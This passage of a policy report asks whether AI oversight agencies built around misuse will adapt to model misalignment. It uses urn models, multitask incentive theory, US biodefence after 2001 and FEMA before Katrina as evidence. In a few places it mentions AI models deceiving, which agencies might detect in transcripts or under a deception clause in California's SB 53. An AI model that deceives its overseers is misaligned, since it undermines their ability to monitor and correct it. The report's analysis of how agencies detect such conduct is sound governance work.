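As *n* grows, this approaches (*k*/*n*)^4. The chance that misuse's share settles below half is (1/2)^4, or 1 in 16, and the chance that it settles above 90% is 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%. An agency that starts with a four-to-one bias towards misuse is therefore much more likely to end up working almost entirely on misuse than mainly on misalignment.

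These results rely on the strong assumptions that what comes up next depends only on the urn's contents, that every draw adds exactly one ball, and that nobody otherwise adds or removes balls. The table shows what happens to the misuse share under other assumptions.

| Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Start with 40 misuse balls and 10 misalignment balls | The chance of settling below half falls from 1 in 16 to about 1 in 216,000 |
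| Add three misalignment balls at the start | The expected share falls from 80% to 50% |
| Add three misalignment balls once the urn holds 80 and 20 | The expected share falls from 80% to 78% |
| Outside events decide half the draws, split evenly between the two kinds | The expected share falls to 65% after 16 draws |
| Outside events decide a tenth of the draws, split evenly | The expected share falls to 65% after about 5,600 draws |

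Intervening early takes far less effort, because the three balls that would balance a new agency would hardly affect a mature one. The last two rows matter even more for AI governance. If outside events decide any fixed fraction of an agency's work, the original bias eventually disappears, but how long this takes varies enormously with that fraction. A behaviour trigger would bring in work that the agency did not choose, whereas a harm trigger would probably bring in mostly the kind of work it already does.

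Real institutions depart from the model in ways that can weaken or strengthen the advantage of size. A scandal can add many balls at once, and a legislature can set money aside for a new unit. Balls also disappear as staff retire and old tests go out of date. But the advantage of size may be stronger than the model assumes. For example, if the chance of drawing a colour rises with the square of its share, one colour eventually takes over almost completely, which is closer to the lock-in that Arthur describes.

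### Measured and unmeasured work

Staff may also neglect a new problem because nobody can reward them for working on it. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled workers who divide their effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. They used the model to explain why an employer might sensibly pay a fixed wage even when good measures of output exist.

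Take a workplace inspector who looks for both safety violations, which are easy to count, and long-term health hazards, which are not. For a fixed salary, the inspector willingly works 40 hours a week and spends 20 on each. Each task benefits the public by 20 times the square root of the hours spent on it, so the total benefit is:

20√20 + 20√20 ≈ 179

The employer now offers a bonus of $4 for every hour spent on safety violations. Suppose that going beyond 40 hours costs the inspector the equivalent of *e*²/2 dollars in tiredness, where *e* is the number of extra hours. The next hour of work then costs about *e* dollars, so the inspector stops at four extra hours. Moving an hour from health to safety earns $4 at no cost, so all 44 hours go on safety. The public benefit becomes:

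20√44 ≈ 133

The inspector works 10% more but produces 26% less benefit. Any bonus for safety alone would lead the inspector to shift all effort away from health hazards, and the employer would do better to pay no bonus.

The result is this extreme because the inspector has no preference between the two tasks. An inspector who got satisfaction worth more than $4 an hour from health work would ignore the bonus, so professional pride can protect work that nobody measures. Another remedy is to give the tasks to different people, because a bonus for one task then can't draw effort away from the other.

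According to davekasten, Wilson found that inspectors at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration concentrated on clear but minor safety violations, which they could easily write up, at the expense of more serious health hazards. The agency's rules encouraged this. Few of the more than 4,000 general industry standards it adopted in its first year dealt with health, and in 1978 it revoked 982 of its original standards, many of which critics had ridiculed as trivial.

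*Too Many Things to Do* (Biber, 2009) applies similar reasoning to whole agencies with several goals. Biber's thesis, as quoted in Government Executive's *When Goals Collide* (2008), is that agencies will systematically underperform on goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more measurable ones. An agency that manages public forests can measure timber sales much more easily than forest health, but it will neglect forest health mainly where it conflicts with selling timber.

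Misalignment is hard to measure, as the problems with propensity evaluations show, but work on it conflicts with misuse work only sometimes. The two conflicted over internet access in the UK institute's July tests. But someone checking transcripts for dangerous biological advice could also look for signs of deception with little extra work. Biber's theory therefore predicts neglect mainly where the two kinds of work compete for the same staff or need opposite test conditions.

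Separating conflicting goals also carries risks. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* warns that putting some goals first can lead an agency to neglect the others, while dividing them between units can cause coordination failures. The CIA's bin Laden unit illustrates the second risk, since its expertise did not ensure that other agencies heard about al-Mihdhar in time.

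### Layering, conversion, drift and displacement

Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen argued in 2005 that institutions change gradually as well as in the crises that break lock-in, and described several ways this happens. *Characterising institutional change* (2011) summarises two of them, layering and displacement. In layering, people add new elements to an existing institution, which slowly alter its structure. In displacement, a secondary arrangement becomes dominant, as free-market rules did in some economies in the 1980s. In conversion, people keep an institution but use it for a new purpose. In drift, the rules stay the same while the world changes around them, so their effect changes.

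In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, Mahoney and Thelen connect each kind of change to two conditions: whether opponents can block a formal change to the rules, and how much discretion people have in interpreting or enforcing them.

| Type of change | Can opponents block new rules? | Discretion in applying the rules | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layering | Yes | Low | From 1958, Britain added life peers to a largely hereditary House of Lords |
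| Drift | Yes | High | The US federal minimum wage stayed at $7.25 for years after 2009 while prices rose |
| Displacement | No | Low | Free-market rules replaced older economic controls in the 1980s |
| Conversion | No | High | The March of Dimes, an American charity founded to fight polio, turned to birth defects in 1958 |

The reasoning behind the table is that reformers who can't remove or reinterpret a rule can still add something beside it, which is layering. If they can't remove it but officials have wide discretion in applying it, those officials can let it become outdated. Where nobody can block reform, people will replace a rigid rule but may put a flexible one to new use.

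The minimum wage drifted even though employers have almost no discretion about paying it, because Congress had fixed it in dollars and opponents could block an increase. So drift doesn't require discretion, and a rule with a fixed number in it may be just as vulnerable as one that leaves room for discretion.

The March of Dimes is the clearest example here of a scaffolding effect. Once vaccines had brought polio under control, the charity still had its fundraisers, volunteers and public reputation, and could use them for another cause. It also had an unusually strong reason to change, since its original problem was disappearing. AI agencies lack that reason, because misuse is growing and will keep their existing staff busy.

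Layering, conversion and drift all have parallels in AI governance. The European Commission added a "serious cybersecurity breach" to its reporting form without amending the AI Act, which is layering. The UK AI Security Institute has mostly layered alignment research onto its misuse work, but its new network controls and internet access rules are early signs that its hacking tests are being converted. Conversion probably matters more for safety, because it changes what existing staff do. California's SB 53 could drift, since nobody has to review its definition of a reportable incident as agents become more capable.

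### Signs of lock-in and scaffolding

The table lists several signs, based on the theories, that an outsider could check. Each row pairs a sign of mission lock-in with the corresponding sign of a scaffolding effect.

| What to check | Sign of lock-in | Sign of scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| New hires and money | Misalignment gets no more than its existing share | Misalignment gets clearly more than its existing share |
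| Classification of cases | Staff file cases under old headings even when the records describe a model's own conduct | Staff add a heading and go back over old cases |
| Conflicts between old and new work | The old routine wins by default | Staff change or drop the old routine |
| Targets and promotions | The agency rewards only what it already counted | It also rewards work whose results are hard to count |
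| Response to a new duty | The agency delays, or tries to pass the duty on | It asks for the powers it would need |
| Speed | It takes as long as a new body would | It produces useful work much sooner than a new body would |

The row on hires follows from the urn. Suppose an agency has 80 people working on misuse and 20 on misalignment, and can hire ten more. If it allocates the new posts in proportion to existing staff, misalignment should receive about two. If misalignment gets six, someone has deliberately changed the agency's direction. Four would be weak evidence of a deliberate change, because ten independent hires, each with a 20% chance of going to misalignment, would put four or more there about 12% of the time. Even a clear result shows only that the agency is making an effort, since new staff may end up doing familiar work under a new title.

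Classification is probably the easiest sign to test. An outside reviewer could take a sample of closed cases, remove the agency's labels and have specialists sort them again. If the specialists found misalignment in many cases that the agency had filed as software faults, the old categories would be hiding the new problem. The specialists would have to work from the original records, because a summary written by an investigator looking for a human culprit may leave out what the model did.

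Speed is the hardest to judge, because it requires comparing an old agency with a new body, not just with the agency's own plans. An old agency that took a year to produce its first useful test would be quick if a new body needed three years to hire staff and gain access to models.

An agency can also show signs of both at once. In July, the UK institute was quick to recognise an alignment problem but had been slow to change its test rules. It therefore makes more sense to judge a particular unit or procedure than a whole institution.

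### Explanations after the fact

Theories like these can seem to explain any outcome once it is known, because an agency's success with a new problem can be attributed to existing skills that served as scaffolding, and its failure to lock-in. In the disagreement over the CIA, for example, the same bin Laden unit can count as proof of adaptation or as a minor exception to failure. In *Path Dependence*, Page (2006) complains that people apply the term to almost any process in which someone can find or claim increasing returns. Wilson even doubted that anything worth calling organisation theory would ever exist.

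The objection is strongest against general statements such as "history matters". More specific claims can be proved wrong. Biber's theory would be less credible if agencies regularly did well on goals that were hard to measure and conflicted with measurable ones. The urn model would be wrong about an agency whose early balance of work had no effect on its later balance. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would not apply to workers whose unmeasured work was unaffected by bonuses for measured work.

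A fair test requires choosing the signs, thresholds and deadline before the outcome is known, and including agencies that attracted no attention. Researchers tend to study disasters, so they hear much more about agencies that failed to adapt than about those that took on new work quietly.

California could provide such a test in 2027. Opponents of stricter AI rules have already won a veto of one bill and a late narrowing of another, so they can evidently block formal change. If SB 53 leaves officials little discretion over which incidents count, Mahoney and Thelen's scheme predicts layering, in which legislators pass new laws alongside the incident definition without changing it. But the law's deception clause leaves a good deal to judgement, and a researcher who rated discretion as high would predict drift instead. Anyone using the scheme to forecast should settle that rating before the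 session starts.

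## Bioterrorism preparedness in natural epidemics

After anthrax letters killed five people in 2001, the United States spent billions of dollars preparing for another biological attack. The big emergencies of the next two decades were natural epidemics, so officials had to use those preparations against them instead. AI agencies founded to deal with misuse face a similar change when a threat has no human attacker. These agencies are too new to have much of a record, but auditors have been examining American biodefence for about twenty years.

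### What the United States built

The anthrax attack was discovered through ordinary medical work. *Anthrax Bioterrorism* (Hughes and Gerberding, 2002) recounts that an infectious disease doctor in Florida became suspicious about a patient, and that laboratory staff helped show that someone had mailed anthrax spores. There were 22 cases. An estimated 10,000 people might have been exposed and needed preventive drugs, but the advice from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was confused and late, according to *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*.

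Some preparation had begun before the attacks of 2001. Henderson (1998), in *Bioterrorism as a public health threat*, named smallpox and anthrax as the agents of greatest concern and argued that a credible response required substantial new money at every level of government. Congress started a stockpile of drugs and vaccines that year, but gave it only $51 million annually. Political support grew after the attacks. *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19* describes large investments in countermeasures and public health programmes, and a Bioterrorism Act that passed in 2002 by nearly unanimous votes.

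| Programme | Start | Money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic National Stockpile | 1998, under its present name since 2002 | $51 million a year at first; $845 million in 2022 | Holds drugs, vaccines and equipment for emergencies |
| Laboratory Response Network | 1999 | Federal funds, partly through the state grants | Links laboratories that can identify dangerous agents |
| State preparedness grants | Greatly expanded in 2002 | About $1 billion in 2002 | Pay for health department staff, plans and exercises |
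| Project BioShield | 2004 | $5.6 billion for its first ten years; $780 million in 2022 | Buys products against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats |
| Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) | 2006 | BioShield money and its own development budget | Helps companies with the late stages of developing drugs, vaccines and tests |

The 2004 BioShield law also gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a power called emergency use authorisation. It allows the FDA to permit an unapproved product, or a new use of an approved one, for the length of an emergency.

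The stockpile's legal mission was broad from the start. The 2002 act directed the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to prepare for "a bioterrorist attack or other public health emergency". The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006, which created BARDA, put the all-hazards approach into its title. But the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023) found that the last plan before COVID-19 still concentrated on influenza and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. In the 18 years before the pandemic, officials made little use of their authority to prepare for other natural epidemics.

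### Smallpox vaccination in 2003

In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced a plan to vaccinate health workers against smallpox, whose last natural case was in 1977. Officials hoped for up to 500,000 volunteers in the first stage, but fewer than 40,000 civilians took part.

The National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program* explains how the programme differed from typical public health programmes. Health departments usually weigh a vaccine's risks against a disease whose cases they can count. In this programme, there were no smallpox cases, the reasons for vaccinating came from national security, and health workers had to get used to new restrictions on information. Volunteers therefore had little basis for judging whether the vaccine was worth its risks.

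Biodefence drew on the ordinary public health workforce, which took staff away from routine care. Nurses and administrators who ran smallpox clinics could not do their usual work at the same time. Markowitz and Rosner, in a report for the Milbank Memorial Fund, conclude that the federal shift towards smallpox and the war in Iraq reduced the early potential to improve services that both biodefence and general health depended on. They also blame the states' financial crises, so the smallpox campaign can't account for the whole loss.

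Cohen, Gould and Sidel (2004) are harsher in *The pitfalls of bioterrorism preparedness*, holding the campaign responsible for several deaths and many serious illnesses and seeing no clear evidence that a threat of exposure to smallpox ever existed. The deaths count heavily against the programme, more so than the lack of a proven threat, because a precaution against a rare catastrophe can be sensible even if the catastrophe never happens. Suppose a campaign causes three deaths but would save 3,000 lives in an outbreak. Counting only deaths, it is worthwhile if the chance of an outbreak is above 0.1%. Officials never published the probability outsiders would need for this calculation, and low turnout reduced the number of lives the campaign could have saved.

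### Influenza in 2009

In 2006, alarmed by bird flu in Asia, Congress gave the Department of Health and Human Services $5.6 billion to prepare for an influenza pandemic. That money had already produced results when H1N1 influenza arrived in 2009, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Influenza Pandemic* (2011). A diagnostic test developed with the money detected the first American case, two vaccine manufacturers had doubled their production capacity, and officials knew whom to call because they had met at planning exercises.

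These successes provide little evidence about whether biodefence helps with natural disease, because Congress had originally provided the money for influenza. Even so, parts of the influenza plan didn't fit the outbreak. Planners had expected a deadlier virus from overseas, so the plan's border and trade measures were of no use against one already spreading in California and Texas.

The stockpile is a better test because it began as a defence against attacks. CDC released a quarter of its influenza supplies on 26 April 2009, and within seven days all the states and nearly all the territories had their share. The shipments included 11 million courses of antiviral drugs and 39 million masks, respirators, gowns and gloves. The transport system worked well in a natural epidemic, although its planners had assumed that states would be ready to receive goods around the clock. Nebraska's delivery,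 which contained only two cases of gloves, came four hours early, at 2:30 in the morning.

The respirators were less useful than they should have been. A respirator has to fit tightly, so hospitals test each model on each worker. The stockpile sent models that many hospitals didn't normally use, and some local officials lacked the equipment to test them.

CDC had planned to ship the H1N1 vaccine to a limited number of sites chosen by state health departments. Instead, it used the distributor for Vaccines for Children, a routine programme that was already delivering vaccines to clinics. State officials generally thought this worked well, apart from a minimum order of 100 doses that was too large for small clinics. Officials in two states told GAO that using the stockpile's sites would have caused logistical problems. The routine programme proved more useful than the emergency system, probably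 because its staff had already dealt with the practical problems.

Good distribution couldn't make up for slow production. HHS had led people to expect 120 to 160 million doses in October, but fewer than 17 million left the warehouses that month. Infections had already peaked by the time everyone who wanted the vaccine could get it.

The respirators became a bigger problem later. The stockpile had distributed 85 million N95 respirators, which filter out about 95% of airborne particles, and had not substantially replenished them by 2020, according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*. *At the Epicenter of COVID-19* counts 100 million masks, perhaps because it includes other types, and reports that none were restocked. The Washington Examiner's *Federal stockpile of N95 masks was depleted under Obama and never restocked* reports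 that a federally backed task force and a trade group had both advised HHS to replace them.

In 2010 HHS planned to spend $257 million of its remaining pandemic funds replenishing the stockpile's influenza supplies, though GAO doesn't say how much of this was for respirators. Officials later had an annual budget of about $600 million and considered lifesaving drugs and equipment more pressing, according to The Fiscal Times' *Number of the Day* (2020).

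### COVID-19

When COVID-19 reached the United States, the stockpile had about 13 million N95 respirators, according to Fortune (2020). Staff again moved supplies quickly. They used a plan written for influenza and sent 90% of the relevant inventory in three shipments between 11 and 24 March 2020, which left almost nothing to send.

*At the Epicenter of COVID-19* estimates that the stockpile's 12 million N95 respirators and 30 million surgical masks were about 1% of what the country needed, which implies a need of about 4.2 billion. If HHS had replaced all 100 million masks, the stockpile would have held 142 million, or 3.4% of the need. Restocking would have protected many hospital workers in the first weeks, but it would not have prevented the shortage.

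From fiscal year 2015 to 2021, HHS committed about $4.8 billion of non-COVID money to drugs, vaccines and supplies for the Strategic National Stockpile, according to GAO's *HHS Should Address Strategic National Stockpile Requirements and Inventory Risks* (2022). Nearly $3.5 billion of that was for anthrax and smallpox, while about $6 million was for personal protective equipment such as masks and gowns.

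This was partly the result of a reasonable rule that gave priority to products nobody could buy commercially. No hospital orders anthrax vaccine, so without the government there would be no supply, whereas masks are normally easy to find. If terrorists attack one city, suppliers elsewhere can send masks, but the rule fails in a pandemic, when every hospital in the world needs them at once. A 2019 government pandemic exercise called Crimson Contagion found that global manufacturers couldn't meet American demand for protective equipment, but HHS issued its report on the exercise in January 2020, too late to act on it.

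Earlier purchases also used up later budgets, because officials had to replace old stock or let it expire. An anthrax vaccine expires after four years and a smallpox antiviral pill after seven. Maintaining a $400 million vaccine stock that lasts four years would cost an average of $100 million a year, before the agency bought anything new. Some products had only one manufacturer, whose main customer was the American government, and experts recommended continued purchases partly to keep production going. Four products from one company accounted for $1.7 billion, more than a third of the total.

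The inspector general also blames a budget that did not keep pace with the stockpile's duties. In most years since 2009, Congress gave the stockpile at least as much as the administration requested, so Congress was not the only cause. While CDC ran the stockpile, CDC officials couldn't request more money for it without cutting other CDC programmes. The stockpile might have done better at an agency with fewer competing programmes, and its budget did begin to rise after HHS moved it to the department's preparedness office in 2018.

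The transfer also caused problems. Two years later, stockpile staff were still switching between two agencies' computer systems and had to interrupt their COVID-19 work to explain their procedures to new colleagues. The expert group that advised on purchases did not meet from 2018 to 2020, so the stockpile relied on a 2016 review. These failures had little to do with a focus on bioterrorism and could also have affected a stockpile designed for natural epidemics.

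The pandemic plans were too focused on influenza to prepare for the testing that COVID-19 needed. Planners had assumed that doctors would recognise influenza by its symptoms, so they didn't require stocks of test supplies. But people with COVID-19 could spread it before they had symptoms or without ever having any, so testing was essential.

BARDA did much better. In April 2020 it committed up to $483 million to Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, having funded the company's work on a Zika vaccine since 2016. Its staff knew how to write development contracts and work with manufacturers, skills that didn't depend on the disease. The FDA then used its emergency power to authorise the first vaccines in December 2020. The vaccines also depended on years of basic research and on huge emergency spending by Congress, but BARDA could spend such money quickly.

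BARDA's skills were general, but its products were often specific to one threat, so the contrast between a flexible BARDA and a rigid stockpile is only partly right. GAO found that about two-thirds of the stockpile's purchases from 2015 to 2021 were products that BARDA had helped to develop, and 77% of the money for those products went to anthrax and smallpox.

The shortage changed what HHS bought for the stockpile. In 2020 and 2021 it used about $5.5 billion in COVID-19 relief money for ventilators and protective equipment, more than the stockpile's ordinary spending on all products over seven years.

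### Mpox in 2022

Mpox, formerly called monkeypox, is caused by a relative of the smallpox virus. When it spread through the United States in 2022, the government already had JYNNEOS, a vaccine the FDA had licensed against both smallpox and mpox, and TPOXX, an antiviral approved for smallpox. This was the clearest case of a product bought to prepare for an attack proving useful in a natural epidemic.

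The stockpile had only 2,400 doses of the JYNNEOS vaccine when the first American mpox case appeared on 18 May, enough for 1,200 people at two doses each, according to GAO's *Mpox Response Highlights Need for HHS to Address Recurring Challenges* (2024). HHS had set these doses aside for laboratory workers and CDC staff. Officials told GAO that they had intended the limited supply for a national security incident or for certain people at high risk, and that this contributed to the delay. HHS took three months to order the right number of doses, according to *GAO report*, a news article from CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre.

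Emergency use authorisation helped stretch the supply. In August the FDA allowed clinics to inject JYNNEOS into the skin rather than beneath it, which reduced the dose from 0.5 ml to 0.1 ml. In principle, 2,400 doses could become 12,000. But the new method needed different needles and syringes, and HHS had no way of supplying them.

TPOXX was available from the beginning because CDC had already arranged for doctors to prescribe it outside clinical trials. Some doctors didn't use the drug because it required so much paperwork, which CDC and the FDA eventually reduced to two forms totalling six pages.

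The laboratory network also had a head start, since CDC had developed a suitable test before the outbreak. At first only the network's laboratories could run it, and doctors had to take two samples from several sores so that CDC could confirm the result. HHS says that national capacity exceeded demand in June, but people in some areas still had trouble getting tested until commercial laboratories joined. Central confirmation makes sense for a few samples from a suspected attack, where a false alarm could cause panic, but it works poorly in an epidemic in which thousands of people visit ordinary clinics.

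Staff were probably the scarcest resource. Most of the state and local officials GAO interviewed said they had too few people or too little money, and some had moved staff from programmes on sexually transmitted infections. Some federal awards arrived four or five months after infections peaked. GAO interviewed officials from only 14 jurisdictions, chosen mainly because they had many cases, so others may have coped better. HHS attributes some of the vaccine problems to local mismanagement.

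Many of these problems had come up before. In 2006, Congress had required a national network for sharing disease data, and HHS still hadn't built it. Three HHS agencies review their own performance after emergencies, but they rarely compare their findings. By December 2023, HHS had yet to carry out 86 of the more than 150 recommendations GAO had made on its leadership of health emergencies.

Some of the help available in 2022 was also temporary. According to Medical Xpress (2024), the emergency declaration and the federal preparedness law that had given health departments extra money and flexibility were no longer in effect in September 2024, when a new strain of mpox threatened to reach the country.

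### Would public health have received the money anyway?

Cohen and colleagues concluded in 2004 that biodefence programmes had contributed to death, illness and waste "without evidence of benefit". They also held biodefence partly responsible for the threat, because investigators had linked the anthrax spores in the 2001 letters to secret American military laboratories. Two years earlier, the same three critics had warned that preparedness could undermine the prevention of other dangers, including new infectious diseases and climate change (Sidel, Gould and Cohen, 2002, *Bioterrorism Preparedness*).

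Their verdict on benefits was fair in 2004, but later events have weakened it. The mpox vaccine and emergency use authorisation both came out of biodefence and helped against natural disease. Gerberding (2020), who directed CDC during the stockpile's early years, told the Senate that the stockpile was critical against outbreaks as well as attacks. A former director has an obvious interest in saying so, but the deliveries in 2009 and 2020 support at least part of the claim.

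The critics' other point, about waste, depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. A defender of biodefence can argue that public health would never have received it. The history before 2001 gives this some support, since warnings like Henderson's had produced only a small stockpile. After the anthrax letters, public health advocates could present their needs as a matter of national security. *Preparing for and Preventing Bioterrorism*, in Issues in Science and Technology, for example, called stronger public health infrastructure the key to the nation's safety.

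Congress has also paid to address natural threats when it was frightened enough. It provided $5.6 billion for pandemic influenza in 2006, as much as BioShield received for ten years, and more than $6 billion during the 2009 pandemic. The strongest version of the defence, that only terrorism could have persuaded Congress to spend the money, is therefore wrong. A more plausible version is that fear of terrorism may have kept funding steadier between epidemics. The influenza money came in bursts, and Tom Frieden, a former CDC director, told Congress in 2020 that such emergency funds are only a temporary fix.

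Even if defenders of biodefence are right about total funding, public health may not have gained. Suppose a state health department would have received an extra $10 million without the fear of bioterrorism. Because of that fear it receives $50 million, but must spend $35 million of it preparing for particular agents. The remaining $15 million is $5 million more than it would otherwise have had. If a smallpox campaign then takes up $8 million worth of its existing staff's time, the gain falls to $7 million, and the department is worse off than it would have been without the fear. In both cases it would have done much better with $50 million to spend freely. Critics tend to compare biodefence with the unrestricted $50 million, and defenders with the $10 million, which is one reason they reach such different conclusions.

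We can't observe how the United States would have prepared for pandemics without investing in biodefence after 2001, but other countries offer some evidence. Australia's medical stockpile held 40 million masks during the 2009 pandemic and only 12 million in January 2020, according to *At the Epicenter of COVID-19*. American spending on anthrax can't explain that decline. Governments may lose interest in masks after a pandemic, in which case a smaller American anthrax budget might not have led to a larger supply of respirators. This evidence is weak because it comes from one country, whose stockpile also had competing priorities.

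The state grants could provide a better test. Each state got a minimum amount, so small states received more per person. Researchers could compare how quickly states with different funding per person found cases or delivered vaccine. They would have to account for other differences between small and large states, such as population density and the strength of their health departments before 2001.

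### General and threat-specific assets

This history suggests investing in general assets, such as laboratories, contracts and staff, and limiting spending on threat-specific ones, such as a vaccine against a single disease. The extreme cases support this. Anthrax vaccine was no use in any of the three epidemics, while emergency use authorisation was useful in all of them, including for an influenza antiviral in 2009. The authorisation power also costs little to keep because it doesn't expire unless legislators set an expiry date.

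The cases in between fit this pattern less well. JYNNEOS was the best tool against mpox, although it looked like a threat-specific product. The laboratory network looked general but slowed access to testing, and the stockpile ran out of masks, which are about as general as medical supplies can be.

Whether an asset can be reused seems to depend more on which features of the original threat it relies on. JYNNEOS relies on the virus being closely related to smallpox and works the same way whether or not someone released it deliberately. The laboratory network's procedures relied on there being few samples, which was true of the anthrax attack but not of mpox. On this view, officials should ask what would have to stay the same for each asset to work, instead of sorting assets into two groups. Asking the same question about AI tests would separate those that need a human attacker from those that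 need only a model capable of an attack.

An asset can also suit a new problem and still fail because there is too little of it or because officials are reserving it for something else. Both happened with JYNNEOS. General assets are especially vulnerable to shortages because they often depend on one another. In March 2020 the stockpile had an excellent transport system but so few masks that it delivered only about 1% of what the country needed. More masks would not have helped without the transport to deliver them.

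HHS did try to account for flexibility. Experts advising the stockpile ranked products on five criteria: how critical they were, how well they worked, how easy they were to use, how hard they were to maintain, and how well they could deal with other threats. Anthrax and smallpox products still received about three-quarters of the money. A flexibility score probably can't change much when replacing expired stock takes most of the budget before the ranking begins.

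In hindsight, almost any outcome can be made to fit the distinction between general and threat-specific assets, as with lock-in and scaffolding. A fairer test is whether an asset's use could have been predicted before the outbreak. JYNNEOS passes because the FDA had already licensed it against mpox, and BARDA's contracting skills pass because it had already used them on several diseases. The grants for staff and planning are harder to judge. They should be among the most general assets, but health departments were short of people in 2022, and the audits don't show how much worse the shortage would have been without twenty years of grants.

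## FEMA inside the Department of Homeland Security and Hurricane Katrina

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates the American government's response to disasters, had roughly the opposite experience to biodefence officials, who had to fight natural disease with preparations made for an attack. FEMA dealt mainly with hurricanes, floods and earthquakes when, in 2003, it became part of the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress had created to stop terrorists. Two and a half years later Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, and the federal response was so poor that the House, the Senate and the White House each held an inquiry. Many emergency managers blamed the new department's focus on terrorism.

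### From civil defence to all hazards

American disaster agencies had already changed their main mission several times. Roberts (2004), in *Reputation and Federal Emergency Preparedness Agencies, 1948-2003*, describes a 1948 report to the defence secretary that proposed a civil defence organisation for both natural disasters and war. Within two years, the first Soviet atomic test and the Korean War had made nuclear attack the overriding concern. Civil defence agencies still helped after floods and tornadoes, but they spent far more preparing for nuclear war.

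President Jimmy Carter created FEMA in 1979 by merging civil defence with more than 100 disaster programmes, which answered to 20 congressional committees. Each programme kept its own political appointees and allies, so FEMA began as a collection of separate offices. Louis Giuffrida, its director under President Reagan, tried to make it a national security agency. His deputy drafted a contingency plan for martial law that would have given FEMA control of the country, and the attorney general objected. Giuffrida resigned in 1985 after a federal investigation into alleged fraud and mismanagement.

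Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in August 1992. FEMA had sent communications equipment ahead of the storm, but it relied on local officials to request what they needed, and the hurricane had left many of them unable to do so. Three days later, Dade County's emergency director asked at a press conference, "Where the hell is the cavalry on this one?" President George H. W. Bush sent nearly 20,000 troops and put the transportation secretary in charge.

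In a study for Congress, the National Academy of Public Administration partly blamed FEMA's security work. About 38% of the agency's staff and 27% of its budget, excluding the disaster relief fund, went to national security emergencies. The academy said the directorate in charge of this work would not lend its advanced communications equipment to disaster teams, for fear of exposing it to an enemy. William Cumming, a former FEMA lawyer, disputed this in an interview with Roberts. He said FEMA had allowed such loans since 1984, and the problem was that it had too few people and too little money for both missions.

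James Lee Witt, who had run Arkansas's emergency services, became FEMA's director in 1993 and organised the agency around the all-hazards approach, which means preparing the functions that many kinds of emergency require instead of planning for one threat at a time. He abolished the security directorate, reassigned more than 100 of its staff and sent its mobile communications vehicles to that summer's floods in the Midwest. FEMA also began sending supplies before a state asked for them. In 1994 Congress repealed the Civil Defense Act, and almost $200 million moved from defence to natural disasters and all-hazards programmes.

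FEMA's reputation recovered quickly. Its performance probably improved too, although Roberts points out that disaster spending rose in the same years and that no catastrophe tested Witt's reforms. A drawback of the reforms was that FEMA favoured the hazards it met most often, even though its mandate covered all hazards. One longtime employee said that Witt had "reduced the importance of some hazards at the expense of others". FEMA turned down an offer to train local responders for attacks with weapons of mass destruction, so the Defense and Justice departments ran the training. (Witt says he asked for the Justice Department's programme and the attorney general refused.)

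### What FEMA lost after 2003

In March 2001 a national commission recommended building a homeland security agency around FEMA. After the September 11 attacks, Congress instead combined 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which FEMA joined on 1 March 2003. President George W. Bush had proposed putting all terrorism preparedness inside FEMA, but Congress split the work between FEMA and the Office for Domestic Preparedness, which came from the Justice Department and had close ties to law enforcement.

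The first homeland security secretary, Tom Ridge, then moved most of FEMA's preparedness grants to that office. Ridge wanted police and emergency planners to prepare together, since an attack, unlike a hurricane, can be prevented. But the grants had given FEMA a reason to work with states between disasters. Bruce Baughman, Alabama's emergency director, told senators, "The only time we see the FEMA staff is when we have a disaster." Ridge's successor, Michael Chertoff, announced in July 2005 that FEMA would also lose its remaining preparedness work. That change took effect in October, after Katrina, so it can't have weakened the response.

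The House select committee's *A Failure of Initiative* (2006) counts 448 posts that moved from FEMA to other parts of the department in 2003. This figure overstates the harm to disaster work, because 200 of the posts belonged to the inspector general's office and 206 to a fund for shared services. Vacancies probably did more harm. When Katrina struck, FEMA, an agency of roughly 2,500, had about 500 empty posts, and eight of its ten regional directors were temporary.

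Officials disagree about how much money FEMA lost. Its director, Michael Brown, testified that the department had taken $77.9 million over three years. The department's finance chief conceded only $25 million from FEMA's base budget, and other officials said the charges paid for services shared by all the department's agencies. The department also refused to give FEMA $100 million in new money for catastrophic planning in the 2004 fiscal year and $80 million for national response teams in 2005, according to *The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)*, a chapter of the Senate committee's 2006 report on Katrina.

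FEMA's director also stopped reporting directly to the president. Roberts considered this a serious loss, because Witt's influence had depended heavily on his relationship with President Clinton. Brown often bypassed Chertoff and went directly to the White House, and he testified that he had repeatedly warned the president's staff that FEMA could not handle a catastrophe. The Senate committee could not verify the warnings because the White House withheld information. If Brown was telling the truth, he had access to the White House but could not get what he asked for. Brown was also not a senior disaster professional, and the House Select Committee doubted that the president had received adequate advice from one.

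### Planning for terrorists and preparing for floods

GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005), released less than three weeks before Katrina, examined how far preparations for terrorism and natural disasters overlapped. DHS based its planning on 15 hypothetical emergencies: 12 terrorist attacks, an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. Planners left out floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster, and other emergencies that they thought responders were already prepared for or that the 15 scenarios covered.

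DHS used these scenarios to derive 36 capabilities that local responders would need. GAO found that 30 of them, including every capability for response and recovery, applied to both terrorist attacks and natural or accidental disasters. Of the other six, five concerned preventing attacks, for example by analysing intelligence, and one concerned protecting infrastructure from terrorists.

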